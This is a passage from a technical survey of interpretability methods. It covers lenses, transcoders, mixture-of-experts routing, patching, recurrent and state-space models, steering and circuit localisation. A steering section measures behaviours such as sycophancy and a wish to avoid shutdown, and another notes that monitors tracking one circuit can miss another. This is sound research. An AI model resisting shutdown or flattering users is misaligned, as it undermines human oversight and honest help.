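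scores = LN(rₗ + later updates) W_U

LN stands for the normalisation. The logit lens drops the later updates and decodes what is already there:

LogitLens(rₗ) = LN(rₗ) W_U

Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, the column for "Rome" is (1, 0) and the column for "Paris" is (0, 1). The model's input is "The Colosseum is in". If we ignore normalisation, its two layers might work as follows.

| Point in the network | Update | Running vector | Score for "Rome" | Score for "Paris" |
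|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | – | (0.5, 1.0) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| After layer 1 | (0.5, 0) | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After layer 2 | (2.0, −0.5) | (3.0, 0.5) | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The lens shows "Paris" ahead at first, then a tie, then "Rome" well ahead. The same sums also divide the final score by source, a calculation called direct logit attribution. Of the 3.0 for "Rome", 0.5 was there at the start, layer 1 added 0.5 and layer 2 added 2.0. In a real model the attribution is only approximate, because normalisation rescales the vector by an amount that depends on all the updates together.

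Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information in an early vector survives to the end unless a later layer cancels it. But early layers may not yet write in the directions that the unembedding matrix uses. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) treats logit lens results from early layers as noisy and inaccurate because those layers are mostly still building features.

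The tuned lens corrects for the difference with a learned translation at each layer:

TunedLens(rₗ) = LN(Bₗrₗ + cₗ) W_U

Training adjusts the matrix Bₗ and the vector cₗ so that the decoded prediction resembles the model's final prediction. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) summarises the original finding that these predictions improve steadily with depth in transformers. But each translation has almost 17 million adjustable numbers for a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so, like a powerful probe, it may decode information that the network has not yet turned into a prediction. The logit lens cannot learn to supply information because it has no adjustable numbers, though it can miss information that is present.

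This derivation does not involve attention. Paulo and colleagues point out that the lenses need only residual blocks that normalise their input before processing it, and they got both lenses to work on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV. An image classifier with residual connections helped inspire the tuned lens. Conversely, the original 2017 transformer normalised the vector after each addition, and it is unclear whether the same reading suits that design. The position of the normalisation step is therefore a better guide to whether a lens will work than whether the model is a transformer.

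A lens outputs only single tokens, which are poorly suited to expressing an idea like "the author is being sarcastic". Barez and colleagues also cover methods that produce whole sentences. Patchscopes copies a vector from one run into a new prompt and has the model describe it, and LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations. The descriptions are easier to read than a list of tokens, but a fluent model can produce a plausible description that is false. An investigator still has to check it, for example by changing the vector and seeing whether the behaviour changes as the description implies.

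Transformer layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream, so the stream as a whole is a real unit. Its axes are arbitrary, so an investigator can't treat its individual coordinates as units and still has to find meaningful directions in the stream and trace what they do.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Sparse autoencoders find directions, but they do not show how a feature in one layer produces a feature in another, because a nonlinear feed-forward network stands between them. A transcoder replaces that network. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, it imitates what a feed-forward layer does to its input instead of reconstructing activations. In a simple form,

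FFN(x) ≈ Dz, where z = max(0, Ex + b) and few entries of z are above zero

Each entry of z is a feature. Its row of the encoder E determines what the feature reads from the residual stream, and its column of the decoder D determines what it writes back.

Anthropic researchers used transcoders in 2025 to build attribution graphs, which map how features contribute to one another and to the output on a single prompt. They used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can write to all later ones. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes the key simplification as a local replacement model that makes the path through the residual stream linear and freezes attention. Between two features, everything is then addition and multiplication by fixed numbers. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

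Aₛₜ = aₛ · wₛₜ, with wₛₜ = eₜᵀJdₛ

Here aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ is the direction s writes, eₜ is the direction t reads, and J carries the vector through the frozen layers between them.

Suppose a feature for the Colosseum has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 into a feature for Italian cities, so it contributes 1.5 to that feature's activation. If a feature for the words "is in" contributes 0.4 and the Italian cities feature has a constant of −0.9, its activation is 1.5 + 0.4 − 0.9 = 1. An investigator can account for the whole activation this way and then trace the largest contributions back to the input tokens. Because the full graph is too large to read, she first removes connections with negligible weights and groups related features by hand or with a clustering program.

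The arithmetic is exact for the replacement model, but a transcoder reproduces the feed-forward layer imperfectly, so part of the original computation ends up in error terms that have no interpretation. Because attention is frozen, a graph can show that information moved from "Colosseum" to the last position, but not why the head attended to "Colosseum". A graph of the induction head would omit the most interesting step for the same reason. Attribution graphs are therefore best treated as a source of hypotheses, which the investigator can test by changing the features in the original model.

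A transcoder may not always be necessary. According to the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If that is right for a given layer, an investigator could build the graph from the layer's existing neurons.

### How a router chooses experts

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, the router multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix to get one score for each of the small networks, or experts. It keeps the k highest scores and ignores the rest. The output is a weighted sum over the chosen experts:

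y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x)

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token and k is 2, only the first two run on that token. Under a common rule, a softmax over their two scores gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Mixtral-8x7B uses 2 of 8 experts per token in each layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128. Without intervention, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers usually add a loss term that rewards an even distribution.

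Early analyses mostly failed to find experts divided by subject, with one for medicine and another for law, as the name "expert" suggests. The developers of Mixtral, for example, saw no obvious relationship between experts and the topic of a text. Two studies from 2026 propose different alternatives to division by subject.

### Narrow tasks or unrelated features

Herbst and colleagues began with the neurons inside the experts. They compared 12 models, some MoE and some ordinary (dense), on 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and natural language. For each concept, they picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between examples with and without it, and trained a small classifier on those neurons alone. A concept has a monosemantic neuron if the classifier needs only one, and is spread out if it needs dozens. They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and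 combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found.

Experts did better than dense layers, and the difference was largest with one neuron. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion parameters per token, also did better than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts at a time, did noticeably worse than Qwen3, which activates about 6%. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparser routing makes neurons less polysemantic.

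The comparison favours the experts in two ways. It takes the best result from any expert in any layer, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts, while a dense model has one feed-forward network per layer. It also tests each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it, and Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a coarse filter. If 90% of those tokens contain the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive has an F1 of 0.95, so the score depends heavily on the balance of those tokens. The trend across models is harder to dismiss, but the models differ in more than their routing.

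Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. For each one, they found the 20 passages in which it added the most to the residual stream, measured by gᵢ‖Eᵢ(x)‖. A language model wrote a one-sentence label based on these passages and the tokens that the expert promoted according to the logit lens. A second model then used the label to tell 10 passages where the expert was active from 10 where other experts were. Most labels scored above 0.8. Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in fine-grained tasks. For example, one OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another completes chemical and biological suffixes, and one in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

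To test the labels further, they wrote new sentences in which a given expert should promote a particular word, such as "room" after "the elephant in the". The expert was among the top eight contributors to that word in most cases, but OLMoE sends each token to only 8 of 64 experts, so this shows little more than that the router chose the expert. The router did not choose the expert in 80% of control prompts, compared with 87.5% of tokens for an expert picked at random. The labels seem to predict routing much better than chance on the matching sentences, but the test is weaker evidence that each expert has one job.

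In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue for the superposed specialisation hypothesis, which holds that an expert serves a collection of unrelated fine-grained features, much as a polysemantic neuron does. They expect this because text contains far more fine-grained topics than a layer has experts, so topics must share experts, and topics that rarely occur together interfere less when they share an expert. The pressure to use all experts evenly also encourages this, because a training batch with few subjects must still be spread over every expert, which splits each subject up.

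They tested the hypothesis on OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b, using sparse autoencoder features as stand-ins for fine-grained topics. For each expert, they estimated how much each feature raised the expert's router score above the selection threshold, and kept the 20 features that most distinguished it. They had a language model describe every feature, then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features should fall into one cluster. On average they fell into 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so experts are more coherent than chance but closer to chance than to a single subject.

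Requiring an expert's features to fall in one cluster is a demanding standard, because an expert that really specialized in medicine might have features for anatomy, drugs and hospitals in three different clusters. But the individual descriptions do not look like parts of a larger subject. For example, one expert responded both to preprocessor directives in C and to herbs and spices.

Lasy and colleagues also compared explanations. RouterInterp gives a language model examples grouped by feature, including cases where the feature was active but the router did not choose the expert, and asks it for a single description. They tested how well the description predicted routing on new passages, with 15 positive and 85 negative examples for each expert.

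| Source of the explanation | F1 on OLMoE-1B-7B | F1 on gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| RouterInterp | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The scores of about 0.3 to 0.4 for Herbst and colleagues' method do not directly contradict the 0.8 they reported, because the tests differed. Herbst and colleagues used 10 positive and 10 negative examples, so always answering yes would give an F1 of 0.67. With the 15 positive and 85 negative examples used for the lower scores, it would give 0.26. Herbst and colleagues also chose test passages where the expert was most active and used a scoring model with a looser standard for a match. On OLMoE, 19% of the descriptions that Lasy and colleagues produced with the rival method were so narrow that they scored zero. Even RouterInterp's descriptions are far from complete,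 and they depend on the quality of the sparse autoencoder.

### Can both studies be right?

The two findings about polysemanticity are compatible, because an expert could handle both preprocessor directives and spices while having a separate monosemantic neuron for each. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work on toy models, in which experts stored their features cleanly. That work concerned an expert's weights, whereas RouterInterp concerns the router's decisions.

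The labels are harder to reconcile. If OLMoE's tokens are spread roughly evenly, each expert processes about one token in eight. Closing brackets in LaTeX cannot be an eighth of ordinary text, so an expert with that label must mostly process other tokens. Herbst and colleagues chose passages where the expert has its largest effect, so the label may correctly describe what the expert does there, but it can't describe everything the expert does. They do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic, but their proposal to treat the whole expert as an interpretable module seems too strong for these models.

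Attribution graphs offer a little evidence for the same compromise. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* includes a preliminary look at graphs for 23 short prompts in two MoE models. After inspecting a handful manually, the researchers suggest that a feature may consist of a few neurons within one expert, and that the same expert may serve several features. In five layers of one model, pruning the graph removed every neuron from the chosen experts. The researchers can't yet tell whether those experts matter less or the method handles them badly.

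The sequence of experts that a token passes through may be a more coherent unit than any single expert. *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026) builds on a finding by Ye and colleagues that single experts are polysemantic while paths across layers group tokens by function. A colon takes one path in "10:30" and another before a type in Python code. Athmaram and colleagues forced the Python colon onto the path for times in Qwen3-30B-A3B by adding a constant to the router scores of the experts on that path. The share of digits in the text that followed rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path.

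Paths for topics had much less effect on the text. A path built from Chinese religious words raised the probability of English religious words about sevenfold compared with a random path, but only to 0.8%, and the model did not start writing about religion. Of nine topics, religion and money responded strongly, law weakly and the other six not reliably. The intervention also raised the chosen expert's weight from a typical 0.42 to about 0.96. At a weight of 0.42, the religious expert still had an effect and a random one did not. The choice of expert therefore matters, but the extra weight explains part of the size of these effects.

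In the standard models studied so far, an expert is a real unit of computation because it either runs as a whole or does not run, but treating it as a unit of meaning is mostly a convenience. Some experts may still be single-purpose, and developers can design a model to have more of these.

### Patching when the routing can change

Routing also complicates activation patching. In an MoE model, a patch can change which experts run in later layers, whereas in a dense transformer it changes only the vectors that later layers receive.

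Suppose a later router picks the expert with the highest score, and expert P scores 2.0 while expert Q scores 1.9. On this token, P would add 5 to the score for "Rome" and Q would subtract 1. A patch in an earlier layer that lowers P's router score by 0.05 has no effect through this layer. A patch that lowers it by 0.15 makes the router switch to Q, and the score for "Rome" falls by 6. The investigator may conclude that the patched component held important information about Rome, when it only changed which of two closely scored experts the router picked. Gradients don't reveal this sensitivity, because the slope is zero on both sides of the switch.

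One solution is to hold the routing fixed. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* to test whether single experts support factual recall. They ran prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", added noise to the vectors for the subject, and measured how far the model's preference for "Virginia" over "Milan" fell. They then restored the output of one MoE layer from the clean run. Finally, they restored only one expert's contribution, defined as the difference between what it added in the clean and noisy runs.

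In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring layer 44 raised the preference for the true answer by 0.90 on average. A single expert, number 69, accounted for 0.46 of that, or 51.4%, and did much better than other active experts in the same layer. In Mixtral, the most promising expert did worse than its neighbour, and only the pair that the router had chosen stood out from other pairs of the same size. An investigator who patched whole layers would have seen a successful restoration in both models and missed this difference. Qwen3 uses eight experts per token and Mixtral uses two, so a model that uses more experts does not necessarily spread a fact more thinly, and the class of network is not enough to infer how a fact is spread. The two models differ in too many ways to explain why the results differed.

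Lu and colleagues kept the routing fixed, so they measured what expert 69 contributes under the routing that occurred, which they clearly distinguish from the effect of removing it. If the expert were removed, the router would pick a replacement and change the weights of the others, and later layers might choose different experts.

In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the later choices matter by replacing experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B and recording how the score difference between two possible answers changed. They also tried to predict that change from gradients and second derivatives, without running the altered model. The table shows the results for 24 multiple-choice questions.

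| | Qwen3.6 | Gemma4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error, later routers free to choose | 0.0553 | 0.1215 |
| Prediction error, later choices fixed | 0.000249 | 0.001385 |
| Average size of the effect that remains with fixed choices | 91.2% | 92.8% |

With the later choices fixed, the predictions were almost exact, so nearly all of the error came from switches between experts, as in the example with P and Q. Calculating derivatives at 20 points instead of 5 barely reduced the error. Xu and colleagues reduced it by 60 to 63% on Qwen3.6 and 22 to 47% on Gemma4 by adding an estimate of the switches, but their current program takes longer than running the interventions.

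In the last row, effects are about as large on average with the later choices fixed as with the routers free, but the prediction errors suggest that some individual effects change considerably. An investigator who patches an MoE model should therefore run the experiment both ways. If the results agree, she can attribute the effect to the component she patched. If they differ, part of the effect comes from experts that later routers brought in, and she would need to compare the experts chosen in the two runs to identify them.

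## Recurrent and state-space models: reading the hidden state

A transformer keeps keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text, and an investigator can look up how much weight an attention head gave to a particular word. A recurrent model keeps only a fixed-size hidden state. The smallest public Mamba model, for example, has 1,536 channels in each layer and stores 16 numbers per channel, so its state holds 24,576 numbers per layer however much text it has read. To find out which earlier words influenced the output, an investigator has to work from the state or from the rule that updates it.

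### Memory cells in LSTMs

Researchers examined hidden states long before the transformer. Barez and colleagues mention work from 1991 in which Jeffrey Elman tracked the state of a simple recurrent network as it read a sentence word by word. He used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most.

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, looked at single units instead. They trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or in the source code of the Linux kernel. An LSTM has a vector of memory cells c, which it updates at every character:

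cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g

hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate f sets how much of each old value stays, the input gate i sets how much of the new content g enters, and the output gate o sets how much of each cell's value the rest of the network receives. The gates range from 0 to 1, and the network computes them from the current input and the previous h.

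Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character of a text according to the value of one cell. One cell started each line at a high value that fell slowly until the next line break, as a counter of line length would. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, or rose in value as the code became more deeply indented. One quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back through only 100. Over 230 characters, a forget gate of 0.99 would shrink a stored value to a tenth unless the network kept refreshing it. The researchers found several cells whose forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost all the time.

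These cells show that a network can learn a readable memory without anyone designing it. Quotation marks and brackets are easy to see in coloured text, but most of what a language model has to track is not. *LSTMVis* (2016), which introduced a tool for exploring hidden states over time, called it unclear whether recurrent networks naturally discover phrases, grammar or topics.

### Mamba and RWKV

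Transformers mostly replaced LSTMs in language modelling, partly because an LSTM has to process a training text one step at a time. Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent designs from 2023, avoid this by restricting the update rule. Paulo and colleagues explain that the restricted rule is associative, so a computer can group the steps in any way, like the terms of a long sum, and work on many groups in parallel.

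Mamba is a state-space model. Each channel of a layer takes in one number xₜ per token and puts out one number yₜ:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here Aₜ sets how much of the old state stays, Bₜ sets how the new input enters, and Cₜ sets how the layer reads the state. Earlier state-space models used the same three quantities at every step. Mamba computes Bₜ and Cₜ from the current token, along with a positive step size Δₜ that determines Aₜ:

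Aₜ = exp(−aΔₜ), where a is a learned positive number

If a is 1, a step size Δ of 0.1 keeps about 90% of the old state, and a step size of 3 keeps about 5%. The step size also multiplies the new input, so a token with a large Δ largely replaces the old state, while a token with a small Δ barely changes it. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) treats Δ as an input gate.

RWKV computes a weighted average of the values v from the current and earlier tokens. In its fourth version, the weight of an earlier token i at the current position t is proportional to exp(kᵢ − (t − 1 − i)w), where kᵢ depends on the token and its neighbour and w is a learned rate of decay. With w = 0.1, a token loses about a tenth of its weight with each step. The model doesn't have to store earlier tokens because it can keep running totals of the weighted values and the weights.

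### An attention matrix without attention

The simple update rule also makes it possible to recover a weight for every earlier token. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, start with an empty state and substitute each step into the next:

h₁ = B₁x₁

h₂ = A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂

h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃

Multiplying the last line by C₃ gives the third output as a weighted sum of all three inputs. In general, the weight of input j in output i is

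αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ (AᵢAᵢ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁) Bⱼ

for inputs up to position i, and zero for later ones. Cᵢ acts like a query and Bⱼ like a key. The product between them has no counterpart in ordinary attention. It measures how much of input j is left after all the updates since.

Take a state with a single number, and let A = 0.5 and B = C = 1 at every step. The matrix for three tokens is

α = [[1, 0, 0], [0.5, 1, 0], [0.25, 0.5, 1]]

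In the last row, (0.25, 0.5, 1), the first token's weight has been halved twice and the second token's once. Setting A₃ = 0 clears the state before the third token enters, and the last row becomes (0, 0, 1). In Mamba, A never reaches exactly zero, but a large Δ can bring it close.

Once the state is cleared, the first two tokens cannot affect any later position through this channel. For example, if a fourth token arrives with A₄ = 0.5, its row is (0, 0, 0.5, 1). In a transformer, by contrast, a head can ignore the first token at one position and attend to it strongly at the next.

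Mamba also has far more of these matrices than a transformer has attention patterns. A tiny Mamba image classifier has 384 channels per layer, each with its own matrix, whereas a comparable transformer has 3 heads per layer. Ali and colleagues produce a single heatmap by averaging the matrices over the channels and then combining the layers with attention rollout. Mamba uses no softmax, so its weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. If a token has a weight of 2 in one channel and −2 in another, the two cancel in the average, even though the token affected both channels.

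The derivation does not carry over to every recurrent network in a useful form. Ali and colleagues prove that earlier state-space models such as S4 mix tokens with fixed weights, so the matrix is the same for every text and can't explain why the model treated one text differently from another. In an LSTM, the gates depend on the previous hidden state, so the mixing weights do too. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) reports that linear recurrent networks with multiplicative interactions could learn to behave as attention layers, while LSTMs and the simpler gated recurrent unit did not. Using this method therefore requires knowing the model's update rule, because the labels "recurrent" and even "state-space" are too broad to show whether the method will be useful.

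### What the matrix leaves out

The matrix α describes only the recurrence, and a Mamba layer has other parts. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token with its neighbours, and a nonlinear function called SiLU acts on the result. Afterwards, a gate multiplies each output by a number computed from the same token. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, write each of these parts as a matrix and multiply them together:

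H = W α Z M

M represents the convolution, Z the effect of SiLU, and W the gate. The paper derives similar matrices for RWKV and for Griffin, another recurrent design. It also tests how much each part matters by leaving parts out and measuring how well an image classifier's heatmaps overlap with the true object outlines, using intersection over union.

| Parts included in the matrix | Overlap with the object |
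|---|---|
| All parts | 62.5% |
| All except SiLU | 62.4% |
| All except the gate | 55.8% |
| The recurrence alone | 53.2% |
| All except the convolution | 50.6% |

Leaving out only the convolution gave a worse result than keeping only the recurrence. The parts evidently do not contribute independently, and including more of them in the matrix does not always improve the result.

Zimerman and colleagues also tested the maps by removing pixels in order of importance and computing a score from the remaining accuracy. When they removed the most important pixels first, their maps scored 11.4 and the older attribution maps scored 16.6 (lower is better). When they removed the least important first, their maps scored 51.3 and the older ones 39.6 (higher is better).

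The convolution has an identifiable function in at least one task. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines small models that read key-value pairs and later have to produce the value for a given key. The convolution shifts each key by one position so that it lines up with the value that follows it, and the recurrence can then store the two together. In a transformer, an earlier attention head performs the same shift for an induction head. The study found no clear pattern in the hidden state as the model stores it, but projecting the state onto the vocabulary revealed a table of which value went with which key.

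Even the full matrix H can't be used to predict what would happen if an input changed, because each token also helps to set A, B and C. It correctly describes only how the layer combined a given set of inputs. In the three-token example, the third token has a weight of 1 whether A₃ is 0.5 or 0. If A₃ is 0, the third token also erases the other two tokens' contributions, but the matrix doesn't show that the third token caused this.

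Layer-wise relevance propagation requires the total relevance score to stay constant. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) explains that the same input dependence in Mamba's recurrence violates this requirement, so state-space models need dedicated rules.

### Steering, lenses and probes

Some interpretability methods need only a model's activations, not an implicit attention matrix. In an early broad test, Paulo and colleagues took three such methods that had already worked on transformers and applied them to Mamba and RWKV.

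The first was steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. For each of seven behaviours, such as sycophancy or a wish to avoid being shut down, they used pairs of multiple-choice prompts. One prompt in each pair ended with the answer that showed the behaviour, and the other ended with the opposite answer. The steering vector is the difference between the average activations:

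v = E[r | behaviour] − E[r | opposite]

where r is the residual stream at the answer letter. They added v, multiplied by a number between −3 and 3, and measured how the probability of the behaviour changed.

In Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters, the largest change was about 0.15, for survival instinct. In BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, it was about 0.2, for hallucination. These figures are for different behaviours, and each comes from the layer with the strongest effect, so they do not directly compare how easily the two models can be steered. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed in either model. At seven billion parameters, steering changed some behaviours less in RWKV than in Llama 2, but its effects in RWKV were more consistent across layers.

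The logit lens and the tuned lens followed the same overall pattern as in transformers, with the tuned lens predicting better at every layer. But in Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses mostly returned the word the model had just read. This happens because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn words into vectors and vectors back into words, a design choice unrelated to recurrence. Decoding an almost unprocessed vector therefore gives back the input.

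The researchers fine-tuned models to answer truthfully when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested whether the probes could find the true answer to hard questions with Bob. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple probe based on the difference between two averages scored an average of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, but its scores varied widely by subject. On sentiment, it scored 0.98 on Mamba and 0.97 on BTLM, while on squaring numbers it was close to chance in both models.

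### Steering the state itself

Recurrent models can also be steered through their recurrent hidden state, which transformers lack. Paulo and colleagues computed a second steering vector from this state, s, using the same formula with s in place of r. The vector changed the behaviour of both Mamba and RWKV. Using both vectors together was slightly more effective than using one, but the combined effect was less than the sum of their separate effects. This is probably because changing the residual stream already alters the state, so the second intervention partly repeats the first.

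State steering can also be simpler to apply. Ordinary steering adds the vector at every position as the model writes. Because the state persists, the researchers could add a state vector once, just before the answer. With a vector built from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English", RWKV wrote a requested story about dogs in French.

Results differ between later models. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) adapts the Jacobian lens to recurrent states. The lens uses derivatives to estimate which words an internal vector makes more likely. On Mamba-2, the state alone revealed intermediate concepts better than the residual stream did in all six groups of tests. Editing the residual stream and the state together raised the number of trials in which the model named a chosen concept from 114 to 333 out of 335. On Mamba-3, however, editing the state alone produced the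 requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing both produced it in none.

So an edit that almost always works in one version of Mamba can fail completely in the next. The pure Mamba models in these experiments were small, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, but the difference between versions is a good reason to test an intervention on the exact model being studied.

### Activation subspace bottlenecks

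Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, used steering to improve performance rather than to change a chosen behaviour. They looked for places where a Mamba model with 130 million parameters passes varied information through few channels, then amplified the activations there.

To choose a layer, they split the model's weights into sparsely used components and measured how evenly each layer relied on them. One measure, entropy, peaked at layer 20. Removing that layer also changed the model's output far more than removing either neighbour. Within the layer, they used the implicit attention matrix to weight the hidden states and combine them into a summary:

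summary = Σₜ w̃ₜhₜ

where w̃ₜ is the rescaled importance of position t. They kept the parts of this summary that varied most between texts, on the assumption that these depend most on Δ. They then set each part to zero in turn to see how much the model's predictions suffered. Finally, they multiplied 435 of these subspaces by 5 and another 155 by 2.

This raised performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks, without task-specific tuning. In the original model, success at finding a fact hidden in a long text rose from 84% to 92%.

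The evidence that these gains come from relieving a bottleneck is weaker. The method selected 668 of 768 subspaces and amplified 590 of them, more than three quarters of the total, which is a large share for a bottleneck. The results for IFEval, a test of following instructions, are also inconsistent. Mohan and colleagues report a gain of 17.5% on it, but in their comparison of steering targets, steering the chosen subspaces leaves accuracy unchanged at 72.5%. Steering random subspaces in the same layer lowers it to 67%, and steering other layers lowers it to between 59% and 69%.

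They also trained a modified model, Stable-Mamba, which did better on several long-text tests. However, it combines seven changes that they did not test separately, so its success can't confirm that the bottleneck was the problem.

### The state sink

Many transformer heads put much of their attention on the first token, even when it carries little information. This attention sink arises because the weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful. Mamba has no such constraint, but in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) describe a similar pattern they call the state sink, in which Δ is unusually large at boundary tokens, such as the marker that opens a text and the line break.

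The researchers wanted to know whether the units that show this pattern also produce its effects. Each channel has its own Δ in the first version of Mamba, but Mamba-2 groups channels into heads that share one, so they studied heads in Mamba-2. They measured how much more strongly each head's Δ signal responded to each kind of boundary token than to other text. They counted a head as a specialist if it passed a threshold only for the opening marker. Specialists made up about 5% of all heads in the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2.

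To test whether the specialists had a causal effect, Jiang and Zhang silenced their outputs and measured how much the model's loss rose, then subtracted the rise from silencing equally many random heads. They measured loss in nats, and one extra nat means the probability of the right token falls to about 37% of its former value on average. The specialists passed the test, but so did the 254 heads with the highest activations, only 13 of which were specialists. The table shows the extra loss when the larger model predicts the first eight tokens of a text and when it predicts line breaks.

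| Heads silenced | First eight tokens | Line breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Heads with the highest activations | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Specialists, without the 13 shared heads | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Highest activations, without the 13 shared heads | −0.16 | 1.68 |

The two selections identified different circuits with equally good causal evidence, so a researcher who had run only one of them would have had good causal evidence for having found the circuit.

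The last two rows complicate the result. For line breaks, two sets with no heads in common both do more damage than random heads, which is clear evidence against a unique location. For the first eight tokens, the high-activation set has no clear effect without the 13 shared heads, so most of its success came from them. In a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model, the high-activation heads kept their effect without the shared ones, while the remaining specialists did less damage than random heads. Jiang and Zhang's main conclusion still holds, because at least one of the reduced sets mattered in every case, but "nearly disjoint circuits" describes the line-break result better than the others.

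The researchers identified the specialist heads by their large Δ, but that large Δ seems to contribute little to what the heads do. In another test, changing the input-dependent part of Δ in these heads moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, whereas silencing their outputs moved it by about 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads themselves are clearly important. The larger model found a hidden fact in 30 of 30 trials before the researchers silenced these heads and in none afterward, while silencing other heads with similarly large signals did almost no harm.

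The problem did not appear in the same form in the first version of Mamba. The channels that the probe selected had a clear effect there, and so did changing their Δ, although that intervention was stronger and so not directly comparable. Results from four transformers in the Pythia family were also simpler. Jiang and Zhang suspect that sharing one Δ across a whole head spreads the work over overlapping sets of heads. Grouping the first version's channels at random did not reproduce the pattern, so larger units alone are not the cause. But the two versions also differ in other ways, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of the shared Δ.

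### What it takes to locate a mechanism

Silencing a set of heads can show that the set matters, but a claim to have located a mechanism usually implies that the computation happens only in that set. Two different sets can pass the same test for different reasons. Both may be necessary parts of a single mechanism, like components A and B in Heimersheim and Nanda's example, so a researcher who finds one set has found only half of the mechanism. The sets could also do separate jobs that happen to affect the same predictions.

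A developer who edits one set to remove an unwanted behaviour may leave another route to it intact, and a monitor that tracks one set may miss a change in the other. Two laboratories could also publish different circuits for the same behaviour and each replicate its own result.

Jiang and Zhang propose a check that took just two additional runs in their experiments. After finding a set of units with one probe, researchers run a second probe of a different form, then silence only the units that the first probe found and, separately, only those that the second found. This would be a sensible addition to most studies that locate a behaviour with a single probe, whatever the architecture.

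Silencing both sets at once can help show how they are related, which the check does not reveal. If they are two steps of one process, the joint damage should be smaller than the sum of the separate effects. If each can stand in for the other, it should be larger. Jiang and Zhang tried this with the specialists and a group of heads that respond to exactly two kinds of boundary token. For line breaks in the larger model, the joint damage was 9.36 nats, compared with a sum of 6.63. For the first tokens of a text, it was smaller than the sum. The two groups seem to stand in for each other in one task and have overlapping effects in the other, so a correct account of how they work together may hold only for the prediction that the researchers tested.

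## Whether methods and findings carry over between architectures

A method carries over if it works as well on a second architecture as on the first, and a finding carries over if the second network does the same thing in the same way. Researchers studying a new network need to know which methods carry over so they can choose their tools, and which findings do so they can decide how much to borrow from earlier work. Jiang and Zhang used the same silencing test on Mamba and on transformers, but the results differed from model to model. Steering and the logit lens carried over from transformers to Mamba, but that alone does not show that Mamba computes its answers as a transformer does.

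### Thirteen attribution methods on eight image networks

Researchers developed and tested most attribution methods for images on convolutional networks. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) examined whether the rankings of methods from those tests hold for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They used 13 methods to explain the labels that eight trained networks chose for the same 1,000 photographs.

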